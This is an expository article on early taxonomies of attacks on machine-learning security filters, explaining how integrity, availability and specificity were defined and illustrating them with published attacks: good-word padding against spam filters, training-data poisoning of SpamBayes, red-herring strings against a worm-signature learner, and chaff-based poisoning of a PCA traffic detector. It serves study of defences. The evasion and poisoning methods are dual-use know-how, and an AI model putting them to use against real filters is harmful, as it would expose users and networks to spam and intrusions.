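# Integrity, availability and privacy violations, targeted and indiscriminate, in the first taxonomies of attacks on machine learning

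## Learned filters and the three goals of computer security

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning in the presence of an opponent who wants a system to fail and controls some of the data it receives. The field grew out of computer security, where engineers had begun to use machine learning to catch spam, viruses and network break-ins. Between 2006 and 2011, a group of researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a scheme that classifies attacks on these systems along three axes. "Security violation" is the security goal that an attack defeats, which can be integrity, availability or, from 2011, privacy. "Specificity" is how broad the attacker's target is, ranging from one chosen input (a targeted attack) to a broad class of inputs (an indiscriminate one). "Influence" separates attackers who tamper with the training data from those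 who deal only with the trained model.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) first set out the scheme, with a network intrusion detector as its running example. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) used it to design attacks on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), built a larger framework around the axes, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) presented much the same framework as a journal article. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy. Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar co-wrote all four papers, and Tygar supervised the thesis, so the texts revise a single scheme and their agreement does not independently confirm it.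 The group's later textbook chapter, *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), builds on the 2006 paper, the thesis and the 2010 article.

### What the filters do

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The Berkeley texts deal almost entirely with classifiers that protect a user or system by labeling what comes in from outside as hostile or legitimate. A spam filter sorts incoming email before the user reads it. A network intrusion detector examines traffic for signs that someone is breaking into a machine or has already done so. Traditionally, an expert wrote the detector's rules by hand. Barreno and colleagues gave the usual reason for switching to learned rules, which is that hand-written rules often fail on intrusions nobody has seen before.

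SpamBayes shows how little machinery a learned filter needs. The program breaks each email into tokens (roughly, words) and gives every token a score, which it works out from a training set of emails already labelled as spam or legitimate. The formula that Nelson and colleagues give for the raw score simplifies to

```
score(w) = s / (s + h)
```

where *s* is the share of the training spam that contains the token *w*, and *h* is the share of the legitimate training mail that contains it. If "refund" turns up in 9% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail, its score is 0.9. SpamBayes then pulls each score towards a preset starting value, strongly for a token that few training emails contain and hardly at all for a common one. For a new email it combines the scores of the most significant tokens into a single number between 0 and 1. With the default settings an email at 0.15 or below counts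 as legitimate ("ham", in the jargon), an email above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between gets the label "unsure". The program has only these counts to go on, so anyone who can change the counts can change the verdicts.

An intrusion detector may have to learn without labels. The toy detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006 represents each network event as a point in space and draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the training points. It treats events inside the sphere as normal and events outside it as anomalies. The researchers chose this design because it allows an exact analysis, and they said that it did not represent the state of the art.

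In this literature "positive" means hostile, much as a positive medical test means that the disease is there. A classifier with two classes can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | The classifier treats the input as hostile | The classifier treats the input as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| **The input is hostile** | True positive: spam lands in the spam folder | False negative: spam reaches the inbox |
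| **The input is legitimate** | False positive: a real email lands in the spam folder | True negative: a real email reaches the inbox |

Under this convention, a false positive is a legitimate email that the filter marks as spam. Both false positives and false negatives occur in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues report that a SpamBayes filter trained on 1,000 messages correctly labeled 98% of the legitimate mail and 80% of the spam. An attacker tries to raise one error rate or the other, depending on the attacker's goal. Barreno and colleagues contrast a virus author, who wants false negatives, with an unscrupulous merchant, who wants a competitor's sales traffic to look like an intrusion.

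Real filters do not fit the table perfectly. SpamBayes also has an "unsure" label, and Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad for the user as a false positive, because many mail programs move such messages to a folder that people rarely check. Barreno and colleagues considered classifiers with more than two classes, found that the analysis of errors does not easily generalise to them, and left the matter for future work. They defended their focus on two classes by arguing that most deployed systems draw one distinction that really matters, such as the one between mail the user will see and mail the user never will. This describes spam filters well, but it is a poorer fit for a program that recognises road signs, where mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is not clearly a false positive or a false negative.

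### Training and retraining

To train a classifier is to choose, from some family of candidates, the one that does best on a set of examples. In the common form that Barreno and colleagues use, the learning algorithm picks the classifier *f* that minimises

```
(sum over training examples of loss(y, f(x))) + λ · complexity(f)
```

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its true label, the loss is a penalty for a wrong answer, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalized, since a complicated classifier might fit quirks of the examples and do badly on new inputs. The sum includes only past examples, so a low total suggests good performance on future inputs as long as they come from the same distribution, an assumption called stationarity. An attacker who controls some of the training data, or some of the later inputs, can deliberately break this assumption. The 2010 article describes learning when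 stationarity is broken as the crux of the problem.

Mail also changes for reasons other than attacks. Legitimate mail changes as people change jobs and subjects, and spam changes with the products on sale, so a filter trained only once gradually becomes less accurate. The usual remedy is to retrain it. Barreno draws this process as a loop in which the learning algorithm produces a classifier from the training set, the classifier sorts new inputs, and those inputs join the training set at the next retraining. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for example every week, on the mail of all its users.

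Retraining keeps the filter current, but it also lets outsiders add messages to the training set. Nelson and colleagues consider three ways of retraining. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, any message the attacker sends will be in the next training set. If somebody labels a training set by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labelled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes lets fewer messages in, but the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. In each case, the attacker needs no more access than any other sender of email.

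A causative attack influences the training data so that the learning algorithm produces a worse classifier. An exploratory attack targets the classifier after training, either by sending it inputs it will misclassify or by probing it for information.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Long before anyone worried about learned filters, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted computer security violations into three categories: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. These became the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which security courses teach as the "CIA triad". For example, a clerk who copies a payroll database for a newspaper breaches its confidentiality, and one who raises a friend's salary in it without permission breaches its integrity.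 Someone who knocks the server offline on payday breaches its availability, because the people entitled to use the data can't, even though it remains secret and correct.

Two of the three goals, integrity and availability, appear in the Berkeley scheme, but integrity has changed its meaning. Barreno and colleagues define the integrity goal as preventing attackers from reaching system assets, and the availability goal as preventing them from interfering with normal operation. Availability keeps much the same meaning, since a filter that discards a legitimate email denies its owner the use of it.

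Rewording an advertisement until a spam filter lets it through is a standard integrity violation in the Berkeley scheme, because a hostile input has got past the filter as a false negative. Yet it is hard to find an unauthorised modification here, since the spammer has changed neither the filter nor any message already in the mailbox.

The mismatch also runs the other way. Suppose someone plants messages in the training set so that the filter starts to block a rival firm's email. Here something in storage really has changed, namely the filter's token scores, and an engineer brought up on the 1975 categories might well file the case under integrity. The Berkeley texts file it under availability, since legitimate mail is what the owner loses. (Even the older reading is not clean. The attacker only sent some email, which anyone may do, and it was the owner's own retraining that altered the scores.)

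The two senses of integrity are closer if one also considers the computer that the filter protects. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues reserved "attack" for attempts on the learner and used "intrusion" for attempts on the computer system it protects. A virus that gets through the filter may take control of the computer, which is clearly unauthorised modification. On this reading, a false negative can lead to an integrity failure in the older sense on the computer itself. This reading fits viruses and network intrusions well but spam poorly, because an unwanted advertisement wastes the reader's time and alters nothing else.

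Later usage has not settled on the Berkeley meaning either. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, equates the integrity of a model's predictions with their correctness, which would make a false positive as much an integrity failure as a false negative. Papernot also holds that availability makes sense only for a whole system. For example, if a network controller relies on a learned intrusion detector whose integrity nobody can guarantee, the availability of the entire network may suffer. On this view, an integrity failure in the model can cause an availability failure in the system, whereas the early filter papers treat the two as different kinds of error at the same level.

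Confidentiality, the remaining member of the triad, is not on the 2006 axis. Barreno and colleagues do list making a learner report information about its internal state as a possible aim of an attack, alongside making it mislearn and making it fail through denial of service. They point out that knowledge of the classifier's boundary might let an adversary infer confidential information about the training set, and they pose as an open problem whether one can bound the information a learner leaks. But they mostly treat leaked information as an aid to a further attack, since an adversary who knows where the boundary lies can choose intrusions that fall on the benign side. The axis kept its two values through the thesis and the 2010 article, until the 2011 paper added privacy.

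The Berkeley group probably took its vocabulary from the triad, but this is an inference from the words themselves. None of the five texts credits the triad, or any earlier list of security goals, where it introduces the axis. Saltzer and Schroeder are missing from the reference lists of the 2006 paper, the thesis and the 2011 paper. The thesis has index entries for "assets" and "security goal" but none for confidentiality, and Huang and colleagues trace the taxonomy back only to the group's own work of 2006. The inference still seems fairly safe, because the group uses the language of computer security throughout, including assets, threat models and denial of service, and "integrity" would be a strange word to choose independently for letting spam through. Its 2011 use of "privacy" fits less well, since the triad's word for that goal was already "confidentiality". Seven years later, Papernot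 described sorting attack goals under confidentiality, integrity or availability as the classic presentation of the field.

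## How the 2006–2011 papers define the two axes

The Berkeley texts all define an integrity violation as hostile inputs getting past the classifier as false negatives. They define an availability violation in three different ways, sometimes using two of them in the same paper. Their wording for specificity varies less, but "indiscriminate" usually means one thing for integrity attacks and another for availability attacks.

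### Three definitions of availability

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues called availability attacks a "broader class" than integrity attacks. They defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. This could mean that both kinds of error must occur, or that either kind counts. The second reading better fits their example of an attacker who makes an intrusion detector reject many legitimate web connections, since those errors are all false positives. "Broader" is a little misleading because it suggests that every integrity attack is also an availability attack, and one missed intrusion hardly makes a detector unusable. Presumably they meant that availability attacks can involve more kinds of error.

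In the 2008 spam paper, Nelson and colleagues dropped false negatives and the minimum number of errors from the definition of an availability violation. They define it as creating false positives, which means the filter wrongly removes legitimate mail.

The third definition appears in Barreno's thesis and the 2010 article, where availability attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives". In security engineering, denial of service means keeping people from a system they are entitled to use. The word "usually" allows for attacks that deny service in other ways, but neither text uses it consistently. The 2010 article includes it in the list of definitions but omits it in the commentary just below, and the introduction to the thesis describes availability attacks simply as aimed at false positives.

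Huang and colleagues repeated the 2006 definition almost word for word in their 2011 list of attack types. In their commentary on the list, they first describe an availability violation as denial of service through false positives. They later write that an integrity attacker wants false negatives and that an availability attacker will "also" try to create or exploit false positives, which is closer to the 2006 definition. A reader can therefore cite the 2011 paper for either definition of availability.

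These differences probably don't reflect changes of mind. Barreno was the second author of the spam paper, which appeared in April 2008, and used the looser wording in the thesis filed that May. Nelson and colleagues also said they were describing the scheme in terms of spam filtering to make it concrete, and false positives are the obvious way for a spam filter to keep people from getting their email.

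Still, the definitions give different answers in quite ordinary cases:

| What the attacker brings about | 2006: unusable through errors of either kind | 2008 spam paper: false positives | Thesis and 2010 list: denial of service, usually via false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks most legitimate mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The filter blocks one rival's bid and otherwise works | No | Yes | Yes |
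| The filter blocks nothing and lets nearly all spam in | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| The filter gives correct verdicts, but hours late | No | No | Yes |

The blocked bid is the sort of attack that Nelson and colleagues later built against SpamBayes. Losing one email does not make a filter unusable, so their attack is an availability violation by their own definition but not by a strict reading of the 2006 one.

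A filter that lets in nearly all spam is about as useful as no filter. Under the 2006 wording, this failure is both an integrity violation and an availability violation, so the two categories overlap. If only false positives count as availability violations, every error a two-class filter can make belongs to exactly one category. This makes errors easier to count, but it also means that false negatives can't cause a loss of availability, however many there are.

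Only the definition with the word "usually" can cover attacks that delay a filter's verdicts, because the 2006 and spam-paper definitions both count classification errors, and a slow filter may not make any. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues mentioned attacks that exploit heavy computation, which were later studied under the name "sponge inputs".

None of the definitions neatly covers a SpamBayes filter that labels every message "unsure". Nelson and colleagues point out that such a filter would save its owner no time. It would be useless, as in the 2006 definition, but strictly speaking it would have produced no false positives or false negatives.

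### How narrow a targeted attack is

Barreno and colleagues introduced specificity in 2006 as a continuous spectrum. At the targeted end, the attacker focuses on one input or a small set. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker has a more flexible goal, such as "any false negative", that covers a very general class of inputs.

The thesis and the 2010 article define the targeted end of the axis as an attack on one particular instance, while the spam paper defines it more loosely as an attack on one particular type of email. A type can include many messages, such as the hundreds of bids a competitor might send in a year. An attack on all of them would be targeted by Nelson and colleagues' definition but somewhere in the middle by the 2010 wording. This difference matters little if the axis is treated as a spectrum. The 2010 article notes that all three axes are spectra, "especially this one",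 and Huang and colleagues repeat the remark before sorting attacks into two groups for simplicity.

It is less clear whether the axis counts inputs or the people and services affected. The definitions refer to inputs, but the 2006 paper describes a targeted availability attack as one aimed at a single person or service. Suppose an attack makes a company's filter block every message addressed to one employee. The attack affects many messages but only one person. It is targeted under the 2006 paper's description, but an analyst who went by the number of affected inputs might call it indiscriminate.

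The papers do not use "targeted" for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, a meaning that later became common. With two classes, the distinction between wanting a particular wrong answer and wanting any wrong answer hardly arises, since each input has only one.

### A cost for every verdict

The thesis and the 2010 article also put a number on the outcome of an attack. Barreno and colleagues model the attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker chooses a procedure for producing the inputs that the trained classifier will face and, in a causative attack, a second procedure for tampering with the training data. The algorithm then trains a classifier *f*, the classifier labels a set of evaluation data *E*, and the result of the game is

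```
total cost = sum over all (x, y) in E of C(x, f(x), y)
```

Here *x* is again an input and *y* its true label, and the cost function *C* gives the defender's loss when the classifier answers *f(x)*, with negative values representing gains. For simplicity, the authors assume that a loss for the defender is a similar gain for the attacker. An exploratory attacker can raise the total cost only by choosing what goes into *E*, while a causative attacker can also influence *f*.

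The two axes determine the general shape of the cost function *C*. An integrity attack puts the high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack confines the high costs to a few inputs, and an indiscriminate attack spreads them over many.

For example, a mailbox receives six legitimate messages, L1 to L6, and four spams, S1 to S4. Classifier A's only error is letting S1 through. Classifier B's only errors are blocking L1 to L4. Each error that the attacker wants counts as 1, and every other verdict counts as 0. The targeted integrity attacker wants S1 to get through, and the targeted availability attacker wants L1 blocked.

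| Attack | Errors that cost 1 | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity, targeted | S1 gets through | 1 | 0 |
| Integrity, indiscriminate | Any of the four spams gets through | 1 | 0 |
| Availability, targeted | The filter blocks L1 | 0 | 1 |
| Availability, indiscriminate | The filter blocks any of the six legitimate messages | 0 | 4 |

Filter A makes one error and filter B makes four, so A is much better by error count. B is better against an integrity attacker because it stops all the spam. The targeted rows depend heavily on the choice of target. If the attacker had wanted S2 delivered or L5 blocked, both classifiers would have scored 0.

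The formula can represent the spectrum. If an attacker wants to block L1, L2 and L5, each of those messages gets a cost of 1, and B's total is then 2. Costs can also differ between messages, so a million-dollar contract can have a higher cost than a newsletter.

*C* can assign a cost to any pairing of a true label with a predicted one, so it would also work with more than two labels, a case the authors left to future work. But a classifier with three labels can make six kinds of mistake, and the scheme doesn't determine which of them are integrity violations.

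The 2006 idea of an unusable system fits the formula less well. The formula adds up a separate cost for each input, so the fourth blocked message counts as much as the first. But whether one more error makes a system unusable depends on how many came before it, and the formula cannot express such a threshold.

Nelson and colleagues expect that enough false positives will make the victim switch the filter off, or at least search the spam folder regularly, and either way the victim sees more spam. If the owner of classifier B switches it off, all ten messages arrive, and four false negatives replace the four false positives. Nelson and colleagues classify the attack by the false positives that led the owner to switch the filter off, although its final errors would make it an integrity violation.

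In 2011 Huang and colleagues kept the game but did not sum the errors. Their version ends by comparing each prediction with the true label, and the two axes specify which inputs the attacker wants misclassified. This is compatible with a threshold because it does not require adding up the errors, but it gives no way to rank two successful attacks.

### The eight classes of attack

Two values on each of three axes make eight classes. Barreno and colleagues set them out in a table in 2006. The thesis and the 2010 article have similar tables based on invented scenarios, for an intrusion detector and a spam filter respectively. The 2006 and 2010 entries, slightly reworded, are as follows:

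| Class | 2006: intrusion detector | 2010: spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity, targeted | Get one specific intrusion permitted | Mistrain the filter on one particular spam |
| Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Get at least one intrusion permitted | Mistrain the filter on any of several spams |
| Causative, availability, targeted | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service | Mistrain the filter to block a certain message |
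| Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Cause enough errors to make the learner unusable | Mistrain the filter to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Find a permitted intrusion among a few candidates | Disguise a chosen spam |
| Exploratory, integrity, indiscriminate | Find any permitted intrusion | Disguise any spam |
| Exploratory, availability, targeted | Find a set of inputs that the learner misclassifies | Flood one particular inbox |
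| Exploratory, availability, indiscriminate | No entry of its own | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the causative integrity scenario, the spammer prepares for a campaign by first sending harmless messages that contain the same words as the spam. Barreno and colleagues rearrange the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into the warning "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that checks only which words occur, so if it learns that the warning is legitimate, it will tend to let the advertisement through as well. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one finished advertisement to deliver, and indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and could use any of them.

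In the causative availability scenario, the attacker sends messages that combine spam with ordinary words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In the exploratory integrity scenario, the spammer disguises the message, for example by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms, and does not interfere with training. A spammer with no preference about which spam gets through can try many different campaigns, though the authors warn that a large number of attempts may look suspicious.

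Exploratory availability attacks were harder to define. In the 2006 paper, the indiscriminate cell has no text of its own in either the table of attacks or the table of defences. The entry above it in the table of attacks, finding a set of misclassified inputs, names no particular target and might well apply to both cells. But it is an odd availability attack, since a list of a detector's mistakes does not by itself stop anyone from using the detector. The paper describes exploratory attacks as attempts to discover information about the learner, and it is hard to see how such an attempt could make a system unusable.

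The later texts describe exploratory attacks more broadly, as exploiting misclassifications without affecting training, and they include exploratory attacks on availability. In Barreno's thesis, the attacker sends intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, so the detector blocks that machine. This produces real false positives, because the detector also blocks the machine's legitimate traffic.

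In the 2010 scenario, the attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. Bounce messages, holiday auto-replies and angry complaints then bury the victim's real mail. The filter is right to deliver these replies, because they are not spam, so a cost function that penalises only false positives would put the damage at zero. The general formula could count this damage, because *C* can also assign a cost to a correct verdict, but the paper's description of the cost of an availability attack mentions only false positives.

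Barreno and colleagues also measure the specificity of the flood in inboxes rather than messages. They say that aiming this attack at particular messages makes no sense because it affects the whole inbox.

They thought exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon, and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has better ways to cause denial of service. The only work their survey of published attacks lists under exploratory availability is a 2006 study by Moore and colleagues of denial-of-service attacks on the internet, which did not involve machine learning.

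### "Any one" and "as many as possible"

In the integrity entries for indiscriminate attacks, the attacker needs only one success. The 2006 paper requires at least one permitted intrusion. In the thesis, the attacker has a malicious payload and many known exploits that could carry it, and needs to get only one of them past the detector. In the 2010 paper, a spammer with many variants succeeds if the filter misses any one of them.

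In a causative attack on availability, the attacker in the 2006 paper must cause enough errors to make the learner unusable. The attacker in the 2010 paper tries to block a significant portion of all legitimate mail, so blocking one newsletter would not be enough.

For integrity, "indiscriminate" mostly means that any one success will do, and for availability, that the attacker wants as many successes as possible. The meanings don't line up exactly with the violation types. The 2010 flood of "any of several" inboxes is an availability attack, but one victim may be enough. The forged intrusions in the thesis fit both meanings, since the attacker may pick any convenient machine or switch among many to cause more disruption.

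The sum of costs captures only the second meaning. Add to the earlier example a classifier D that lets all four spams through. Its total under indiscriminate integrity is 4, against 1 for classifier A. A spammer who sent four variants of one advertisement to get a single copy in front of the reader has done equally well against both. To describe this spammer one would take the largest cost instead of the sum:

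```
any one will do:       largest value of C(x, f(x), y) in E
as many as possible:   sum of C(x, f(x), y) over E
```

Both classifiers then score 1.

The attacker can influence the choice of *E*. A spammer who discovers that S1 gets through can send it a thousand times, raising the sum to 1,000. Barreno and colleagues describe exploratory attackers as trying to concentrate the evaluation data on high-cost inputs. The sum is a fair score for a spammer who profits from every copy delivered, but a poor one for a burglar who needs to get in only once. In both cases, it doesn't show how many different inputs would have worked. Barreno's thesis comes close to the distinction when it contrasts a short-term goal, such as a single false negative, with the long-term goal of finding false negatives consistently. It connects short-term goals with games played once and long-term goals with repeated games,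 but it still uses a sum to score a game played once.

A broader aim makes an attack easier under one meaning and harder under the other. Suppose a filter catches each spam with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. A spammer with one fixed message has a 1% chance of getting it through, while a spammer with 100 variants who needs only one success has a chance of about 63%. An attacker who wants to block 100 legitimate messages instead of one has a harder job, because the filter must block all 100.

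Whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate affects the choice of defence. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the position of the boundary between normal and hostile inputs, but only against targeted attacks. They reasoned that a targeted attack depends on how one point or a few are classified, so a small movement of the boundary is more likely to disrupt it. This reasoning makes sense for an intruder with a single exploit, but randomness would do less against one who has hundreds to try. An indiscriminate availability attack is also hard to disrupt this way, because it has to change how a large share of legitimate inputs are classified, and a small random movement of the boundary would reverse only a few of those changes.

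## Integrity violations: letting hostile inputs through

An attacker can get hostile inputs past a learned filter by changing the inputs or by corrupting the filter's training. Spammers were already changing their inputs before the Berkeley group published its taxonomy, padding messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Two other early attacks, one on a worm detector and one on a network monitor, corrupt the training data.

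### Good words

Many early spam filters used a method called naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. With *s* and *h* again standing for the shares of spam and of legitimate mail that contain the word *w*, the weight is

```
weight(w) = log(s / h)
```

The filter blocks a message if the total, plus a constant that reflects how common spam is, exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 8% of legitimate mail, its weight is about −2.1, so adding three such words to a spam message that is 6 points over the threshold gets it through. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, so "meeting" lowers the total as much at the bottom of an advertisement as in a real invitation.

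Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tried this on SpamBayes, which combines its word scores by a different formula but has the same weakness. They added random words to a short advertisement for a spyware remover, making 1,000 variants at each of several lengths. When they added 100 words from a list of common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and the other 57 as "unsure". When they took the 100 words from a dictionary instead, it classified none as legitimate and 978 as unsure. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement reduced the 943 to 735, but all 1,000 variants still got through with 200 common words. A second filter, CRM114, caught every variant. The experiment used only one advertisement, so it can't show how well the method works on spam in general.

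Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), ran a much larger test, with filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. This table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through:

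| How the spammer finds good words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares word frequencies in public texts and in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sends test messages and keeps the first good words found | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Sends more test messages to find the best words | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

For the tests, the spammer needs an account behind the filter to see which messages arrive. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and turns it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it, which leaves a message that only just counts as spam. The spammer then adds each candidate word to this message in turn, and any word that gets it accepted is a good word. To find the strongest good words, the spammer also adds a spammy word and checks which good words still get the message accepted.

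In this experiment, adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Lowd and Meek attributed this to the filters having learned to associate such words with spam, because so many spams already contained them. They also found that the more accurate filter was easier to beat with test messages. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it gave a few words very large negative weights, and adding nine of those words was enough to beat it.

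The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the attacks based on test messages cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on examples of the padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that this defence works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

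In a targeted good-word attack, the spammer has one particular message to deliver and must add enough words to outweigh everything suspicious in it. An indiscriminate spammer can choose a less blatant message that needs fewer words. The effort of finding the words also matters. Lowd and Meek considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu likewise thought it easier to attack one filter shared by a whole organisation than many individual ones. A broad attack may therefore take more work in total but less per delivered message.

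Good-word attacks exploit associations that the filter has already learned. A spammer who can influence training can create new ones. Nelson (2010) showed this with SpamBayes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. He combined the text of legitimate emails with the header of a spam to be sent later, assuming that people would label these messages as legitimate. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes marked less than 20% of the target spam as spam, compared with about 90% before the attack. The attack was targeted, since SpamBayes still caught other spam, which had different headers.

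### Red herrings in a worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. A polymorphic worm changes its bytes with every copy, but some strings of bytes have to stay the same because the worm needs them to exploit a flaw in the victim's software. Polygraph, a system for detecting such worms, looks for these strings. One of its learning algorithms collects samples of a worm, finds every string that appears in all of them, and blocks any traffic that contains the full set, called the worm's signature.

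In *Thwarting Signature Learning by Training Maliciously* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song defeated this algorithm by adding strings the worm didn't need, which they called red herrings. Suppose every early copy of the worm contains 400 of them. Polygraph can't distinguish them from the necessary strings, so its signature requires all 400. The worm then stops including the first red herring, and every new copy gets through. Once Polygraph captures one of these copies, it removes that string from the signature, and the worm drops the second red herring. The signature doesn't work until Polygraph has removed all 400.

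This version requires the attacker to find out when each new signature is in use. In a simpler version, each copy of the worm includes each red herring with probability *p*. If there are α red herrings, then after *s* samples about α·p^s of them will have appeared in every sample by chance, and these end up in the signature. A new copy is blocked only if it contains all of them, so the expected share of copies that get through is

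```
F(s) = 1 − p^(α · p^s)
```

With 400 red herrings and *p* = 0.995, about 242 remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the signature misses about 70% of new copies. The extra strings need not make the worm longer. Newsome and colleagues fitted 400 two-byte red herrings into 800 bytes of padding that a real exploit against a web server already needed.

They also simulated a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while Polygraph monitored 1,000 addresses. Without red herrings, Polygraph needed five samples to produce a working signature, and the worm infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%. Dropping the red herrings one by one raised the number of infected computers to 330,000, and the random version raised it to 305,000. The simulation favoured the defender because it assumed every new signature reached all computers instantly.

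Careful labelling would not have helped, since every sample in the training data really was a worm. A different learning algorithm did help. Polygraph also has a Bayes learner, which sets its threshold by looking at innocent traffic. Red herrings that don't occur in innocent traffic leave this threshold unchanged and only make the worm look more suspicious. (Newsome and colleagues beat this learner with a different method, the correlated outlier attack, which can also make it block legitimate traffic.)

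The worm in the simulation is indiscriminate because any vulnerable computer will do. It needs hundreds of red herrings to keep getting through while Polygraph collects samples. A targeted attacker trying to break into one particular server needs far fewer. If the exploit is new to Polygraph, there is no signature for it and the first attempt gets through. If the attacker's own earlier attempts have produced a signature, one red herring should be enough, because a single copy without it will get past that signature.

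### Turning a traffic monitor's idea of "normal"

The third attack was on a detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004. Internet providers could use the detector to spot floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks. It relies on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on data from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 main nodes. Fifteen two-way links connect the nodes, and each node also has one link for traffic entering the network and one for traffic leaving it, which makes 54 one-way links in all. The detector records the volume of traffic on each link every five minutes. It doesn't directly measure flows, the traffic from one node to another, which may cross several links.

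The 54 measurements at any moment form a vector *x*. Ordinary traffic rises and falls in regular patterns, so most of its variation lies in only four directions. These directions span what the detector treats as the "normal" subspace. The detector subtracts the average traffic *c*, removes the part that lies in this subspace, and raises an alarm if too much is left over:

```
‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q
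```

The four columns of *V* are the normal directions, *I* is the identity matrix, and *Q* is the alarm threshold. The part left over is called the residual.

An attacker who plans to flood one flow can prepare by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow while the detector is collecting training data. Let *r* be a vector with a 1 for every link that the flow crosses and a 0 for every other link. If the attacker adds an amount *a* of chaff that varies independently of the ordinary traffic, the variance in any direction *v* (a vector of length 1) becomes

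```
new variance along v = old variance along v + Var(a) · (v · r)²
```

The increase is largest when *v* points along *r*. PCA selects the directions with the most variance, so the normal subspace turns towards *r*. A later flood of size δ adds δ*r* to the measurements, but most of this now lies in the normal subspace, so little reaches the residual. Steady chaff would be useless because it has no variance and the detector subtracts the average.

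For example, suppose that a network has two links, and that ordinary traffic varies independently on each, with a variance of 100 on the first and 4 on the second. The model's one normal direction then runs along the first link. A flood that adds 10 units to both links leaves a squared residual of 100, which triggers an alarm if the threshold is 50. If the attacker first sends chaff with a variance of 48 across both links, the normal direction turns by 22.5 degrees towards the direction of the flood. The same flood then leaves a squared residual of only about 29, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

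Nelson describes three attackers with different amounts of information. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds chaff only when that traffic is above a chosen level. This attacker adds more chaff when traffic is higher, which exaggerates the existing peaks. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows the limits of the method.

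In the 2008 experiments, the detector missed 4% of floods without poisoning and 24% after a locally informed attacker had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. Using more than four normal directions did not protect it. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence that replaces variance with a measure of spread less sensitive to extreme values, so bursts of chaff have less influence on the normal subspace.

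A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, but the detector retrains every week, so a patient attacker can start with a little chaff and increase it gradually. The researchers called this a "Boiling Frog" attack. Huang and colleagues show results for chaff that grows by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Over 20 weeks, the weekly chaff increases by about a fifth on the slowest schedule and about sixteenfold on the fastest. The two faster schedules make the detector miss many more floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones take much longer but are harder to notice. In the 2008 experiments, when traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

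Huang and colleagues classify this attack as targeted, because the attacker prepares one flow for a later flood. An attacker who could use any flow would have an easier job. Nelson found that the normal subspace already lay close to the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which made floods there easier to hide. Hiding floods on as many flows as possible would be much harder, because the attacker would need to send chaff from many places, and the normal subspace's four directions can't line up with all 144 of Abilene's flows at once.

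### Small movements of the boundary

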